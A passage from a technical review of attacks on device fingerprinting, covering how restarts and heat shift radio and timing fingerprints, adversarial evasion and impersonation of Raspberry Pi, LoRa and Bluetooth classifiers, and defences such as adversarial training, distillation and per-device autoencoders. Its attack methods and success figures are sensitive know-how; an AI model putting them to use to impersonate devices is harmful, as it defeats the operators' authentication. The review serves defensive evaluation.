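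Changing a device's distance from the receiver can make radio identification less accurate. Albousayri and Hamdaoui (2026), in *Dataset and Experimental Testbed for Deep Learning-Based Bluetooth Device Fingerprinting*, trained classifiers on 31 boards one metre from the receiver. At three metres, accuracy fell from over 99% to between 73% and 78% with the raw signal, and to about 90% with the phase derivative.

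### Does a restart change a radio's hardware fingerprint?

AlHazbi, Sciancalepore and Oligeri (2023), in *The Day-After-Tomorrow*, connected six software-defined radios to a seventh by cable, one at a time. Accuracy was about 50% when they restarted the transmitter and receiver between training and testing, but close to 100% when each recording ran for three days without a break. They concluded that restarts were a major cause of the day-to-day losses in accuracy.

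The near-perfect result without restarts has the same weakness that Han found in SMoRFFI, because each transmitter's three days were a single session. The drop after a restart is more informative because it shows that much of what the network had learned applied only to that session.

Irfan, Oligeri and Sciancalepore (2025), in *Shifting Signatures*, found that reloading a radio's firmware also changes its fingerprint. Oligeri and Sciancalepore (2026), in *Beyond Static Signatures*, found that some radios switch between two persistent states after such reloads. The changes disappeared when they synchronised the transmitter and receiver externally, so they attribute the changes to leftover phase and timing errors in the measurement process, not to changes in the hardware.

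This may explain why the Wi-Fi boards did so much better across days, although they too had been switched off and on again. Ordinary sensors don't contain software-defined radios, but the receivers that fingerprint them often do. Restarting the gateway's receiver could therefore affect the identification of every sensor at once. AlHazbi and colleagues always restarted both the transmitter and the receiver, so their results don't show how much of the loss came from the receiver.

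The newest data could support a much better test of how heat affects identification. In *BladeSEI*, White, Jones and colleagues (2026) recorded 12 software-defined radios from one batch, recorded them again the next day, and then again after about five minutes on a 70 °C hot plate. Within the first session, a neural network reached an F1 score above 0.98 when the signal was strong. White and colleagues leave identification across days and temperatures to future work.

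The effect of ageing is similarly unresolved. The 31-board Bluetooth dataset includes recordings made about a year apart, and Albousayri and Hamdaoui suggest using them to measure long-term drift, but they report no result. The message contents also differ between the older and newer recordings, which would make an effect of age harder to isolate.

### Can conditions alone make one device resemble another?

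None of these studies tried to make one device pass for a chosen other by changing its conditions.

In the Raspberry Pi temperature test, the classifier attributed at least 64% of each board's samples to the correct board, so no more than 36% could have gone to any one other board. With a threshold of 0.50, none of the 45 boards would have passed as another. At the 40% accuracy in the Bluetooth results, the classifier might consistently mistake one board for another, but the temperature study reports only overall accuracy, not which boards the classifier confused.

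There is a good reason to expect deliberate mimicry to be difficult. Suppose a fingerprint consists of n independent quantities. Heating board a changes them together, and to pass as board k they must all match at the same temperature T:

|θₐⱼ(T) − θₖⱼ| ≤ δⱼ for every j from 1 to n

Here θₐⱼ(T) is the value of quantity j for the heated board at temperature T, θₖⱼ is its value for the target, and δⱼ is the system's tolerance for that quantity. If the system checks only the carrier frequency, some temperature may well produce a match. If it checks several quantities, a single temperature must bring all of them within tolerance, which is unlikely unless the boards were already similar.

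A small change in conditions is most likely to cause a false match between boards that are already hard to tell apart. In the 2021 Raspberry Pi study, the least recognisable Pi 4 had almost the same median cycle count as another board, and the classifier recognised only 55% of its samples. An attacker who needs one particular identity usually won't have a board that closely matches the target. A classifier that has partly learned its surroundings might even accept an unfamiliar radio without any change in conditions, as happened in *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting*.

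### What isolation and wider training conditions achieve

The 2021 study is the main evidence for isolating the measuring program. The researchers fixed the clock frequencies and reserved a core, as in the later system, and collected ten fingerprints from each board, restarting it and varying the temperature in between. The average true positive rate was 91.9%, and all the boards passed a threshold of 0.50. The researchers also tried four set-ups modelled on earlier methods, without this isolation. Two of them recognised the boards only until the next restart. The other two, with average rates of 27.5% and 19.8%, couldn't identify the boards reliably even without a restart.

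They attribute much of this to how the operating system schedules programs. That is plausible, but the set-ups also measured different things and some used a different kind of classifier, so the comparison doesn't show how much isolation alone contributes.

Isolation should protect well against ordinary background activity and against programs without special privileges. An intruder with administrator rights could turn it off, but the measurements would then probably become unrecognisable, which would alert the operator. Isolation also does not protect against external heat.

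Training under more varied conditions helps with changes that the operator can anticipate. Laor and colleagues restored accuracy to about 90% across ten browser versions by training on several of them. In the 2021 Raspberry Pi study, adding temperature as an input raised the average true positive rate only slightly, from 91.9% to 93.5%, which is consistent with the weak effect of heat on those boards.

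Training on more varied signals isn't always enough. When AlHazbi and colleagues trained on raw signals from up to 12 runs separated by restarts, accuracy didn't improve consistently. They then converted the signals into images showing how often each combination of the two signal components occurred, which averages out much of the noise. With these images, five training runs were enough for over 90% accuracy when the signals were sent by cable. Over the air, across four days with restarts, the images raised accuracy from about 45% to 85%.

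Training a classifier on more operating conditions could also make impersonation easier. A classifier that recognises a device when it is cold, hot or newly restarted has to accept a wider range of measurements as that device's, and an impostor's measurements may fall within that range. These studies measured how often the systems recognised genuine devices under new conditions, but not whether training for those conditions let more impostors through.

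## Can the classifier be misled by an altered input?

A classifier divides all possible measurements into regions, one for each enrolled device. On the Raspberry Pi system, each input contains 2,150 timings, so the regions lie in a space of 2,150 dimensions. The boundary between two regions is where the classifier gives both devices the same score. Evaluation evasion relies on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cross such a boundary.

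Small changes can mislead a classifier because a network adds up the effects of many inputs. Suppose an attacker can change each timing so that it shifts the difference between two devices' scores by 0.01. If all 2,150 changes push the same way, the difference shifts by 21.5, but if their directions are random, most cancel out and the typical shift is about 0.46. Real networks are more complicated, but this is a large part of why a classifier can tolerate ordinary noise and still fail on a deliberate change of the same size.

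Training data also cover only a tiny part of the space of possible inputs, and training does not fix where the classifier's boundaries go in the rest. The classifier can therefore attribute an input to a device even when the input looks unlike anything that device has produced.

A non-targeted attack makes the classifier output any wrong identity, which is enough for disruption. Impersonating a chosen device requires a targeted attack, which must produce that device's identity. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, tested both kinds on ten transmitters using LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio standard for sensors. With full knowledge of the classifier, a non-targeted attack cut its accuracy from 97.6% to 5.2%. A targeted attack of the same strength made the classifier assign only 21.3% of packets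 to the chosen device, and that figure probably includes the tenth of the packets that really came from it. Raising the figure to almost 99% required a disturbance about 300 times as powerful.

### Nine attacks on the Raspberry Pi classifier

In their white-box spoofing experiment, Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues chose one target board from each of the four Raspberry Pi models and altered samples from the other 41 boards to impersonate the target of the same model. They ran nine standard attacks and tuned each for the highest attack success rate, the share of altered samples that the classifier assigned to the target.

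| Attack | Main characteristic | Success rate | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Iterative Method | Many small steps | 88.2% | 12.5 minutes |
| Projected Gradient Descent | More general version of the above | 88.2% | 12.5 minutes |
| Momentum Iterative Method | Many small steps with momentum | 85.4% | 13 minutes |
| Fast Gradient Sign Method | One step | 30.6% | 9 seconds |
| Boundary Attack | Needs only the classifier's decisions | 25.1% | 105 hours |
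| Carlini and Wagner, first version | Seeks a small overall change | 17.7% | 18 hours |
| NewtonFool | Causes errors but doesn't reach a chosen identity | 9.9% | 19.5 minutes |
| Carlini and Wagner, second version | Limits the largest single change | 8.3% | 39 hours |
| Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack | Changes as few values as possible | Failed | – |

The paper's text lists the one-step attack among those above 85%. This is almost certainly an error, because the results table shows Projected Gradient Descent in that group instead, and a later table again gives 30.6% for the one-step attack.

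The strongest attacks succeeded with more than half of the samples from every attacking board. At the system's threshold of 0.50, all 41 boards would therefore have passed as their targets. Other choices of target gave similar results.

The top three attacks are closely related, and two of them have the same success rate to four digits. The experiment is therefore better evidence that one kind of attack works than that three kinds do.

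The low scores further down aren't very reassuring. Several of those attacks are designed to keep the change small, which had no value in this test. An attacker with full knowledge would also choose the attack that works, so the average of the nine scores has no practical meaning.

### When is evasion better than a copied record?

In this experiment, the researchers fed the altered values directly to the model. They set no common limit on the size of the changes, which they considered irrelevant because people don't look at timings the way they look at pictures. They also report no check that a Raspberry Pi could produce the resulting timings.

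An impostor has no reason to stay close to its own board's measurements, but a server can check whether a set of numbers makes sense. For example, the measuring program counts graphics-unit cycles during pauses of 10 and 120 seconds. The graphics unit runs at a fixed frequency, so the second count should be about twelve times the first on any board. An attack that alters the two counts separately could easily break this relation, and a simple rule would catch it without any machine learning. It is unknown whether the successful samples would have passed such a rule.

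Making real hardware run with the altered timings would be even harder, so the 88% applies only to an attacker who can replace the timings before they reach the classifier.

An attacker who can alter the classifier's input already controls the data path and could submit a copied record instead. The classifier recognises an average of about 96% of a board's own samples, and at least 80% for every board. The attacker could also choose a record that has already passed. Copying therefore works at least as well as the best of the nine attacks and requires no knowledge of the classifier.

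Evasion has an advantage when the attacker has no record of the target device, because the white-box attacks need only the classifier and the attacker's own measurements. On this system, it would be unusual for an attacker to have the classifier but no records, since the server that holds the classifier may also hold the enrolment data. It would be more likely if the operator installed copies of the classifier on many gateways and kept the enrolment data elsewhere. Someone who stole a gateway would then have the classifier but no records.

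Evasion could also be worthwhile when a fresh challenge changes the operations to be timed, making old records useless. An intruder's board could still run the requested operations and alter the timings before sending them. The nine-attack experiment had no such challenge, so it doesn't show how well this would work.

The last case is an attacker who can influence only part of the input, perhaps by slowing down the storage card. The attack closest to this case changes as few values as possible, and it failed. However, one failed run is weak evidence, and an older study of other devices found that changing a handful of values can be enough to mislead the classifier.

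### Attackers who see only "yes" or "no"

Of the nine attacks, only the Boundary Attack needs no access to the classifier's internals. It reached 25% after about 105 hours of computing. The researchers ran it against their own copy of the classifier, where a query takes only computing time. On a deployed system, every query is a submission that the server can count. The paper doesn't report how many queries the attack used.

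Garcia, Chhotaray and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle Features of Device Authentication*, limited the number of attempts the attacker could make. They attacked three systems that recognised devices by the timing of USB connections, the timing of network packets, or the requests that Wi-Fi devices send when looking for a network. The attacker owned one enrolled device, had no measurements from the other devices, and learned only whether the system accepted each submission.

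The attacks fooled the systems after only 30 to 80 failed attempts. The table gives the share of attacker-victim pairs for which impersonation succeeded. The figures are for the better of two attack methods, with 500 attempts per attacker.

| System | Without an attack | Random inputs | Up to 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| USB timing | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Packet timing | 1% | 7% | 24% |
| Wi-Fi requests | 0% | 25% | 67% |

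The Wi-Fi result is the least informative, because the test had only four devices and random inputs already succeeded for a quarter of the pairs. One of the two methods needed between 500 and 3,000 extra queries for tuning, which the researchers did not include in their count. At the sixty attempts a day estimated earlier for the Raspberry Pi system, 500 queries would take more than eight days and 3,000 about seven weeks.

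Garcia and colleagues found that no more than five values had to match the victim's for an attack to succeed. These values differed between victims and between attack methods, so a designer couldn't simply remove the weak ones. The total changes were often very large. With the simpler method, they averaged 169% of the size of the original measurements on the USB system and 255% on the packet system. Real hardware might never produce such values, so these attacks too may require control of the data path.

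### One disturbance for every LoRa packet

Many evasion attacks calculate a new alteration for each input. This is impractical against somebody else's radio transmission, because the attacker would have to receive the packet, work out the change and transmit it before the packet ended. Ma and colleagues therefore also tested a universal disturbance, which an attacker calculates once and applies to every packet.

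The attack targeted a classifier trained on ten LoRa boards. Each packet starts with eight identical signals called preambles, which help the receiver synchronise. The system turned these into a spectrogram, a picture of how the power at each frequency changes over time, and processed it further to reduce the influence of the radio path. The transmitters stood two metres from the receiver in an office, with a clear line of sight. Before any attack, the classifiers were more than 92% accurate on several days.

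In the most demanding test, the attacker had no access to the victim's boards or classifier and used a separate group of ten boards and a surrogate model of a different type. The disturbance covered only the last five or six preambles, because an attacker would need time to detect a packet. The victim's classifier misidentified 81.7% of the packets, although the paper's conclusion gives 80.5%. Ordinary noise of the same power caused errors in less than 1%.

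An attacker would apparently not have to recalculate the disturbance often. In a test where attacker and victim used the same boards, a disturbance succeeded 83.8% of the time in August 2022 and about as often on five days in late December and early January. In the harder test with different boards, the results were stable over three consecutive days at the end of January 2023.

These figures count every misidentification as a successful attack, so they measure disruption. The paper suggests that an attacker could use the same disturbance to impersonate any device, but its results don't support that. As the disturbance became stronger, the classifier assigned all packets to one device, which the attacker hadn't chosen. That device's own packets were still identified correctly, which is why the error rate levelled off at 90% with ten devices. An operator would probably notice if the classifier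 suddenly identified ten sensors as one.

The claim of "almost no prior knowledge" is also slightly overstated. The attacker knew the radio standard and which part of the packet the classifier examined. The paper describes only one receiver model and one way of processing the signal, which the attacker and the victim apparently both used. All ten of the victim's boards were the same model as half of the attacker's. In Albousayri and Hamdaoui's terms, this is closer to limited access, where the attacker controls the victim's receiver, than to no access.

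### Why attacks carry over between classifiers

The LoRa attack relied on transfer, in which an input altered to mislead one model also misleads another. This can happen because classifiers trained on similar data for the same task often have similar decision boundaries. An earlier study, *Adversarial Attacks on LoRa Device Identification and Rogue Signal Detection* (2023), found some transfer even between different tasks, identifying a device and detecting an intruder. Transfer remains central to newer research on learned radio systems. In *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* (2026), the attacker uses several surrogate models at once to improve the chance of misleading an unknown receiver.

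Ma and colleagues measured transfer between six networks: two convolutional (CNN) and four recurrent (two LSTM and two GRU). The table gives the range of error rates when the surrogate and victim were different networks. The maximum is again about 90%.

| Surrogate | Victim: CNN | Victim: LSTM | Victim: GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 52.3–57.4% | 80.2–86.1% | 64.6–74.5% |
| LSTM | 49.4–78.5% | 90% | 87.2–90.1% |
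| GRU | 72.9–87.1% | 90–90.1% | 90% |

The results for recurrent networks support the paper's conclusion that transfer works best between similar architectures, but the results for convolutional networks (CNNs) do not. A disturbance calculated on one CNN worked better against every recurrent network than against the other CNN, and the best surrogate for attacking a CNN was a GRU. The attacked network's sensitivity seems to matter at least as much as its similarity to the surrogate.

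An attacker who can't see the victim's classifier can't tell which surrogate to use. Against one of the CNNs, the error rate varied from 49.4% to 87.1% depending on the surrogate. The 81.7% comes from one of nine combinations of surrogate and victim in the final test, so it shouldn't be taken as what an attacker could generally expect.

### Would the disturbance survive transmission?

In the LoRa study, the boards sent only ordinary packets over the air. Ma and colleagues added the disturbance later, on a computer, to the processed spectrogram that the classifier received. They describe this as a worst case for the defender. In their test of real-time timing, they also injected the disturbance directly, with part of it missing.

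The difference is important because adding two spectrograms isn't the same as adding two radio waves. If S is the signal's strength at one frequency and moment, V is the disturbance's, and φ is the phase difference between them, the receiver measures the power

|S + V|² = |S|² + |V|² + 2|S||V| cos φ

Adding the spectrograms of the signal and the disturbance sums their powers but leaves out the interference between them. If the disturbance has 1% of the signal's power, its own power adds 1%, while the interference can add or remove up to 20%, depending on the relative phase. An outside attacker would find it very hard to control this phase, because it depends on both transmitters and both paths. A transmitted disturbance might still cause many errors, but the calculated pattern wouldn't arrive intact.

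In *Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-Based Wireless Systems*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) present what they call the first hardware platform for attacks on wireless systems that use machine learning. The particular difficulties they identify are the lack of synchronisation between the two transmitters and the effect of the radio path. The attacker's radio also adds its own fingerprint, which is why Smailes and colleagues insisted on including real radios in their satellite experiments.

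Attackers who alter their own transmission avoid the synchronisation problem. *Hacking the Waveform* (2020) tested a classifier that had to distinguish five radios of the same model, all sending the same Wi-Fi signal. The attacker transmitted altered signals and used the classifier's output scores to improve them. The success rate was 79% to 97%, compared with 30% for replay, and depended on how much the attacker could change the signal.

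The classifier identified the genuine radios only 59% of the time, so it recognised the best altered signals more reliably than the real devices. The altered signals evidently fit the classifier's boundaries better than the radios' own signals. There is no obvious reason for an attack tuned this way to work equally well on another classifier. The attack also requires scores that a gateway does not have to reveal.

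In the same paper's simulations with 500 Wi-Fi devices, attackers couldn't imitate the ten devices that the classifier recognised worst, but they succeeded up to 62% of the time with some of the ten it recognised best. A device can be hard to impersonate simply because the classifier has hardly learned to recognise it.

A device can also alter its own signal to hide its identity. *Erasing Radio Frequency Fingerprints via Active Adversarial Perturbation* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with five software-defined radios on a 4G network. The radios altered only their pilot signals. When the alterations were designed with full knowledge of the classifier, they hid the radios' identities without measurably harming communication at the strengths used. This is good evidence that evasion can work over the air, but it covers only avoiding recognition, and the five radios were of two different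 makes.

Impersonation usually requires a readable message as well as the right identity. Albousayri and Hamdaoui tested a standard targeted disturbance, injected directly, on 12 Bluetooth boards. A small disturbance did only a few percentage points better than guessing, even with full access to the victim's receiver and classifier. A larger one succeeded about 63% of the time, but only with full access, and it corrupted 14.63% of the bits. A gateway would normally discard a message with that many errors.

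Some disturbances do less damage. In *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (2022), transmitted disturbances raised the share of wrong bits by less than one percentage point compared with equally strong noise, though the classifier recognised types of signal rather than individual devices. *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) describes disturbances confined to the preamble, which leave the message unaltered but work only if the receiver takes the fingerprint from the preamble.

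Evasion looks like a weaker way to impersonate a device by radio than forgery. Against the same Bluetooth classifier, the forgeries described earlier succeeded far more often and needed no access to the victim's receiver or classifier.

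## Which defences work, and how should they be tested?

The four threats affect an identification system at different points, so no single defence stops them all. The table lists the defences against each threat and also covers the case of an unfamiliar device using an enrolled name.

| Threat | Defences | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint eavesdropping | Encryption and restricted access for records; fresh challenges that change the measurement | Relays, and radio signals that anyone in range can record |
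| Fingerprint forgery | Protected measuring software; for radio, a resistant signal representation such as the phase derivative | Attackers who adapt to the representation |
| Context manipulation | Isolation of the measuring program; training under more conditions | External heat, power cuts |
| Evaluation evasion, white-box | Adversarial training; a protected path to the classifier; checks that timings are physically plausible | Attacks designed against the defence |
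| Evaluation evasion, black-box | Hidden scores; a limit on attempts | Inputs prepared on a surrogate model |
| Unfamiliar device under an enrolled name | A separate anomaly detector for each device | Copies of genuine records |

A confidence threshold is missing from the table because most signals from an unfamiliar radio passed one set at 0.95.

Most of these defences restrict what an attacker can reach, but adversarial training and anomaly detection change the classifier. There is little evidence on how well such changes protect device identification. In July 2026, Albousayri and Hamdaoui still described radio fingerprinting's vulnerability to attack as largely unexplored. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues found that earlier papers on attacking device or user identification hadn't tested defences, so they tested two on their Raspberry Pi classifier.

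### How adversarial training and distillation work

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to give the right answer for altered inputs. In its standard form, training looks for parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a genuine input, y is the device it came from, δ is an alteration no larger than ε, and L is the penalty for a wrong answer. The inner step finds the most harmful alteration for the current classifier, and the outer step adjusts the classifier to withstand it. Training repeats both steps, so each version of the classifier learns from attacks on itself. The method doesn't aim to protect against alterations larger than ε.

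Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues describe a simpler form of adversarial training. They generated altered samples with three attacks (the one-step Fast Gradient Sign Method, the Basic Iterative Method and Projected Gradient Descent), added them to the original data and trained a new classifier from scratch. If they generated the samples only once, as the description suggests, the new classifier learned from attacks on the original classifier, which is a weaker form of training.

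Distillation trains a second network on the first one's outputs. It uses the formula for device probabilities with an extra number T, called the temperature:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ / T)

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The first network might give a sample an 80% probability of coming from board 3 and 20% from board 7, where the ordinary label would be "board 3". In defensive distillation, the second network is the same size as the first and learns these softer labels at the same high temperature. The operator then runs it at T = 1. The hope was that softer labels would produce smoother boundaries between devices, which are harder to cross with a small change.

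### What the defences achieved on the Raspberry Pis

The table gives each attack's success rate in percent, from the journal version. It leaves out the ninth attack, which failed against every classifier.

| Attack | Undefended | Distillation | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Iterative Method | 88.23 | 30.24 | 14.82 | 16.31 |
| Projected Gradient Descent | 88.23 | 27.41 | 11.55 | 12.35 |
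| Momentum Iterative Method | 85.37 | 79.50 | 19.18 | 17.84 |
| Fast Gradient Sign Method | 30.56 | 27.25 | 27.04 | 15.61 |
| Boundary Attack | 25.07 | 9.89 | 8.86 | 8.61 |
| Carlini and Wagner, first version | 17.66 | 11.90 | 9.53 | 9.52 |
| NewtonFool | 9.94 | 6.00 | 8.46 | 8.39 |
| Carlini and Wagner, second version | 8.34 | 8.35 | 8.48 | 8.41 |

With both defences, the success rates of the three strongest attacks fell from 85–88% to 12–18%. Accuracy on genuine samples dropped by about 0.02, from roughly four errors per hundred samples to six. The worst board's true positive rate stayed at about 0.80.

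According to the paper, the combination had the lowest attack success rate for seven of the eight attacks that worked. In the paper's table, it is lowest for only four, and for one of those by 0.01 percentage points. The 2022 preprint by Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues makes the same claim, but two entries in its table differ, and there the combination is lowest for three.

Adversarial training provided most of the protection. Adding distillation clearly helped against the one-step attack, but the Basic Iterative Method and Projected Gradient Descent were slightly more effective against the combination than against adversarial training alone. The combination was also unstable in training and took several attempts to produce. These results give an operator little reason to add distillation.

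Several reported success rates stay close to 8.5% whatever the defence. The four target boards make up 8.9% of the 45, and the classifier recognises about 96% of samples, so the targets' own samples would produce a rate of about 8.5% without any attack. The test may therefore have included those samples, although the paper describes using only samples from the other boards. If so, the weakest attacks achieved almost nothing, and the reported 17.84% corresponds to a real success rate of about 10%.

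The paper also compares the remaining success rates with the acceptance threshold of 0.50 and concludes that the defence works. This comparison requires a success rate for each attacking board, but the paper gives only averages for the defended classifiers. An average of 17% could mean that seven of the 41 attacking boards succeed every time and the other 34 never do.

### Scores that disagree with the attacks

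Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues also calculated general measures of robustness. CLEVER estimates the smallest change to an input that would alter the classification, to any wrong device or to a chosen one. Loss sensitivity measures how steeply the penalty L changes when the input changes slightly. Empirical robustness is the average relative size of the changes made in successful attacks, which here used the one-step method.

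| Score | Better when | Undefended | Distillation | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER, any wrong device | Higher | 0.0056 | 0.0058 | 0.0045 | 0.0052 |
| CLEVER, chosen device | Higher | 0.0218 | 0.0239 | 0.0210 | 0.0240 |
| Loss sensitivity | Lower | 5.14 | 4.79 | 6.84 | 6.78 |
| Empirical robustness | Higher | 0.0616 | 0.0613 | 0.0648 | 0.0639 |

The paper lists the combined classifier's rise of about 32% in loss sensitivity as an improvement, although it defines the measure so that smaller values are better. The classifier's CLEVER score for any wrong device also got worse, as the paper acknowledges. The two actual improvements were small, at about 10% and 4%.

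Adversarial training alone did worse than no defence on three of the four scores, yet it cut the success rate of the strongest attacks by more than 60 percentage points. This may be because the scores mostly measure the effect of small changes near genuine inputs, while the attacks could make large ones. Or the attacks may have run into problems that a better attack would avoid. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right, but they don't support a claim of general robustness.

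### Why distillation lost credit

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) introduced the defence for image classifiers. On one network, distillation raised the share of input values an attacker had to change from 1.55% to 14.08%. The paper also reported that distillation reduced the network's gradients by factors of up to 10³⁰, and treated this as reduced sensitivity to input changes.

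A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the input most affects the output, and most white-box attacks follow it. The tiny gradients turned out to be why existing attacks failed. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, showed how this happens. During training, the formula divides the scores z by T, so the network learns to make them about T times larger. In their test at T = 100, the average size of the scores rose from 5.8 to 482. Once the network runs at T = 1, the leading score is far ahead of the others. With a lead of 400, another device's probability is

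e⁻⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹⁷⁴

which is too small for an ordinary 32-bit number, so the computer stores zero. The gradient also becomes zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. The misleading inputs still exist.

Carlini and Wagner designed three attacks that didn't depend on these vanishing values, and all three succeeded on 100% of images, with or without distillation. Raising the temperature had almost no effect on how much an image had to change to fool the network (a correlation of −0.05). They also fooled the distilled network with images prepared on an ordinary one, so an attacker could avoid the difficulty by using a surrogate. In an earlier, shorter paper, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, they reached 96.4% success by slightly changing a standard attack.

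The Raspberry Pi results hint at the same problem. Distillation cut the success rate of the Basic Iterative Method from 88% to 30%, but that of a similar attack with momentum only from 85% to 80%. Momentum keeps an attack moving through places where the gradient is unhelpful, so distillation may mainly have obstructed the search. Loss sensitivity, which measures the average gradient, fell only from 5.14 to 4.79, which counts against this explanation. A few misclassified samples with very steep gradients could have kept that average up, but the paper doesn't give the distribution.

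### Attacks designed against the defence

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one machine learning conference. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise useless to an attacker. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the limits set by each defence's designers. Standard adversarial training held up better, with one image classifier keeping 47% accuracy under attack. Adversarial training therefore has much stronger support than distillation, though mainly against changes of limited size.

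An adaptive attack is designed for the defence it targets. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that every test of a defence needs one, because existing attacks and their settings were developed for older targets. They also tell researchers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. An operator can rely on keeping an encryption key secret because the key is easy to replace, but shouldn't rely on keeping a whole method secret.

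The Raspberry Pi test falls short of this standard. The attacks on the defended classifiers used the settings that had worked best on the undefended one. The adversarial training also used samples from three of these attacks, two of which, the Basic Iterative Method and Projected Gradient Descent, are nearly identical, as Carlini and colleagues point out. A classifier can learn to resist one particular attack without becoming much harder to mislead in general. The Boundary Attack offers somewhat better evidence for the defence, since it doesn't use gradients and was not used in the training. Its success rate fell from 25% to under 9%, but it was already fairly weak against the undefended classifier.

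Athalye and colleagues list signs that a defence is only hiding its gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- Attacks without a size limit don't reach 100% success.
- Random search finds misleading inputs that the other attacks miss.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't increase success.

The adversarially trained Raspberry Pi classifier shows the first of these. The one-step attack succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 12% to 19% for the three many-step attacks. On the undefended classifier, the many-step attacks had succeeded more often than the one-step attack. The attacks used different size limits, so this doesn't prove that the gradients were at fault, but the many-step attacks, which should be stronger, evidently underperformed.

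The failure of an unlimited attack is an especially relevant warning sign in device identification. With no limit on the change, an attack could turn the input into a genuine record from the target device, and the classifier would accept most such records. Successful inputs therefore exist. If an unlimited attack still fails to find one, the search was poor, and the failure is not evidence that the classifier is robust.

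Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues set no common limit on the size of changes, yet none of their attacks reached 100% success, even on the undefended classifier. Carlini and Wagner's first attack succeeded only 17.7% of the time, although it sets no fixed limit and had always succeeded against undefended image classifiers. Converting timings into network inputs may have hindered the attack, or the search may have stopped too early. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether success rises. For unlimited attacks, they recommend reporting how large the change had to be instead of the success rate.

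*Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) reports less suspicious results for image classifiers. Accuracy was 76.31% under a one-step attack and 43.65% under a twenty-step attack. Doubling the permitted change three times lowered accuracy from 43.65% to 10.70%, then 0.49%, then 0%. But a defence can pass these checks and still be insecure. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes one that showed none of the five signs of gradient obfuscation but failed against an attack that accounted for its randomness.

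*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examined thirteen published defences one by one, looked for reasons each might fail and developed attacks to match. This takes a lot of skilled work. A partial substitute is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four varied attacks that has become a popular way to measure robustness, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). Language models may eventually do more of the work, and *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures how well they can break published defences on their own.

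Weak testing occurs in large fields too. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that many academic evaluations of defences for language models still use attacks that don't adapt. *Position* (2025) argues that such models have made robustness harder even to define. A device classifier is a much easier case, because it has a short list of possible answers and each sample has one correct label.

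### One anomaly detector per device

The 45-output classifier has to choose an enrolled board even when the sample comes from a stranger. Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2023), in *Single-board Device Individual Authentication based on Hardware Performance and Autoencoder Transformer Models*, replaced it with a separate detector for each board. Each detector is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its own input. It trains only on its board's data, so it should reconstruct that board's timings well and other boards' timings badly. If x̂ is the reconstruction of x, the detector accepts the sample when

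‖x − x̂‖ ≤ τ

where τ is a limit based on the errors in the board's own training data.

The researchers used the same 45 boards as before and ran each board's detector on test data from the other 44. The detector had never trained on those boards, so this measures how well it rejects unfamiliar devices, which the original classifier's accuracy can't show. On average, a detector accepted 74% of its own board's samples and 6% of those from the most successful impostor. For three boards, the detector accepted between 20% and 45% of the most successful impostor's samples.

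The researchers counted a board as authenticated if the detector accepted its samples more often than any other board's. All 45 boards passed with a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Three older designs authenticated only 32 to 38 boards. They accepted more genuine samples than the Transformer did, 85% to 88%, but also accepted 53% to 67% of samples from the most successful impostors.

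In a second test, on nine boards of three other models, detectors accepted 89% to 98% of genuine samples and at most 4.2% of those from any impostor. But close matches were much less likely with only three boards of each model. On the original 45 boards, results were similar no matter how the researchers split the 100 days of data between training and testing, so there was no obvious ageing over that period.

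The main benefit for an operator is that a new sensor needs only its own detector, while the 45-output classifier would need retraining. Training the Transformer for ten passes through a board's data took under three minutes, but collecting a sample takes much longer. The best results used 100 measurement vectors at a time, and the pauses alone take nearly four hours.

These detectors are suited to the original threat, a copied storage card in an unfamiliar board, provided that the board reports its real timings. They don't help against a copied fingerprint, and the researchers didn't test evasion. An attacker with a copy of the detector could search for inputs that it reconstructs well, but nobody has measured how hard that would be on this system.

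### How often would an impostor pass?

A system that combines several samples can turn a modest success rate per sample into a very low chance of acceptance. Suppose it collects 20 samples and accepts the device if at least half match. If each sample matches independently with probability p, the chance of acceptance is

P = Σ C(20, m) pᵐ (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵐ, summed from m = 10 to 20

where C(20, m) is the number of ways to choose m samples out of 20.

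With the defended classifier's highest attack success rate, 18%, this gives 0.11% per attempt. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.00112)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.106

or about one in ten. A genuine board that matches on 64% of its samples, like the weakest one in the temperature test, would fail about 6.5% of the time.

Real samples are unlikely to be independent, because 20 samples taken from one board on the same day share its temperature and the effects of its last restart. The table compares independent samples with two correlated cases, one with five blocks of four identical results and one with 20 identical results.

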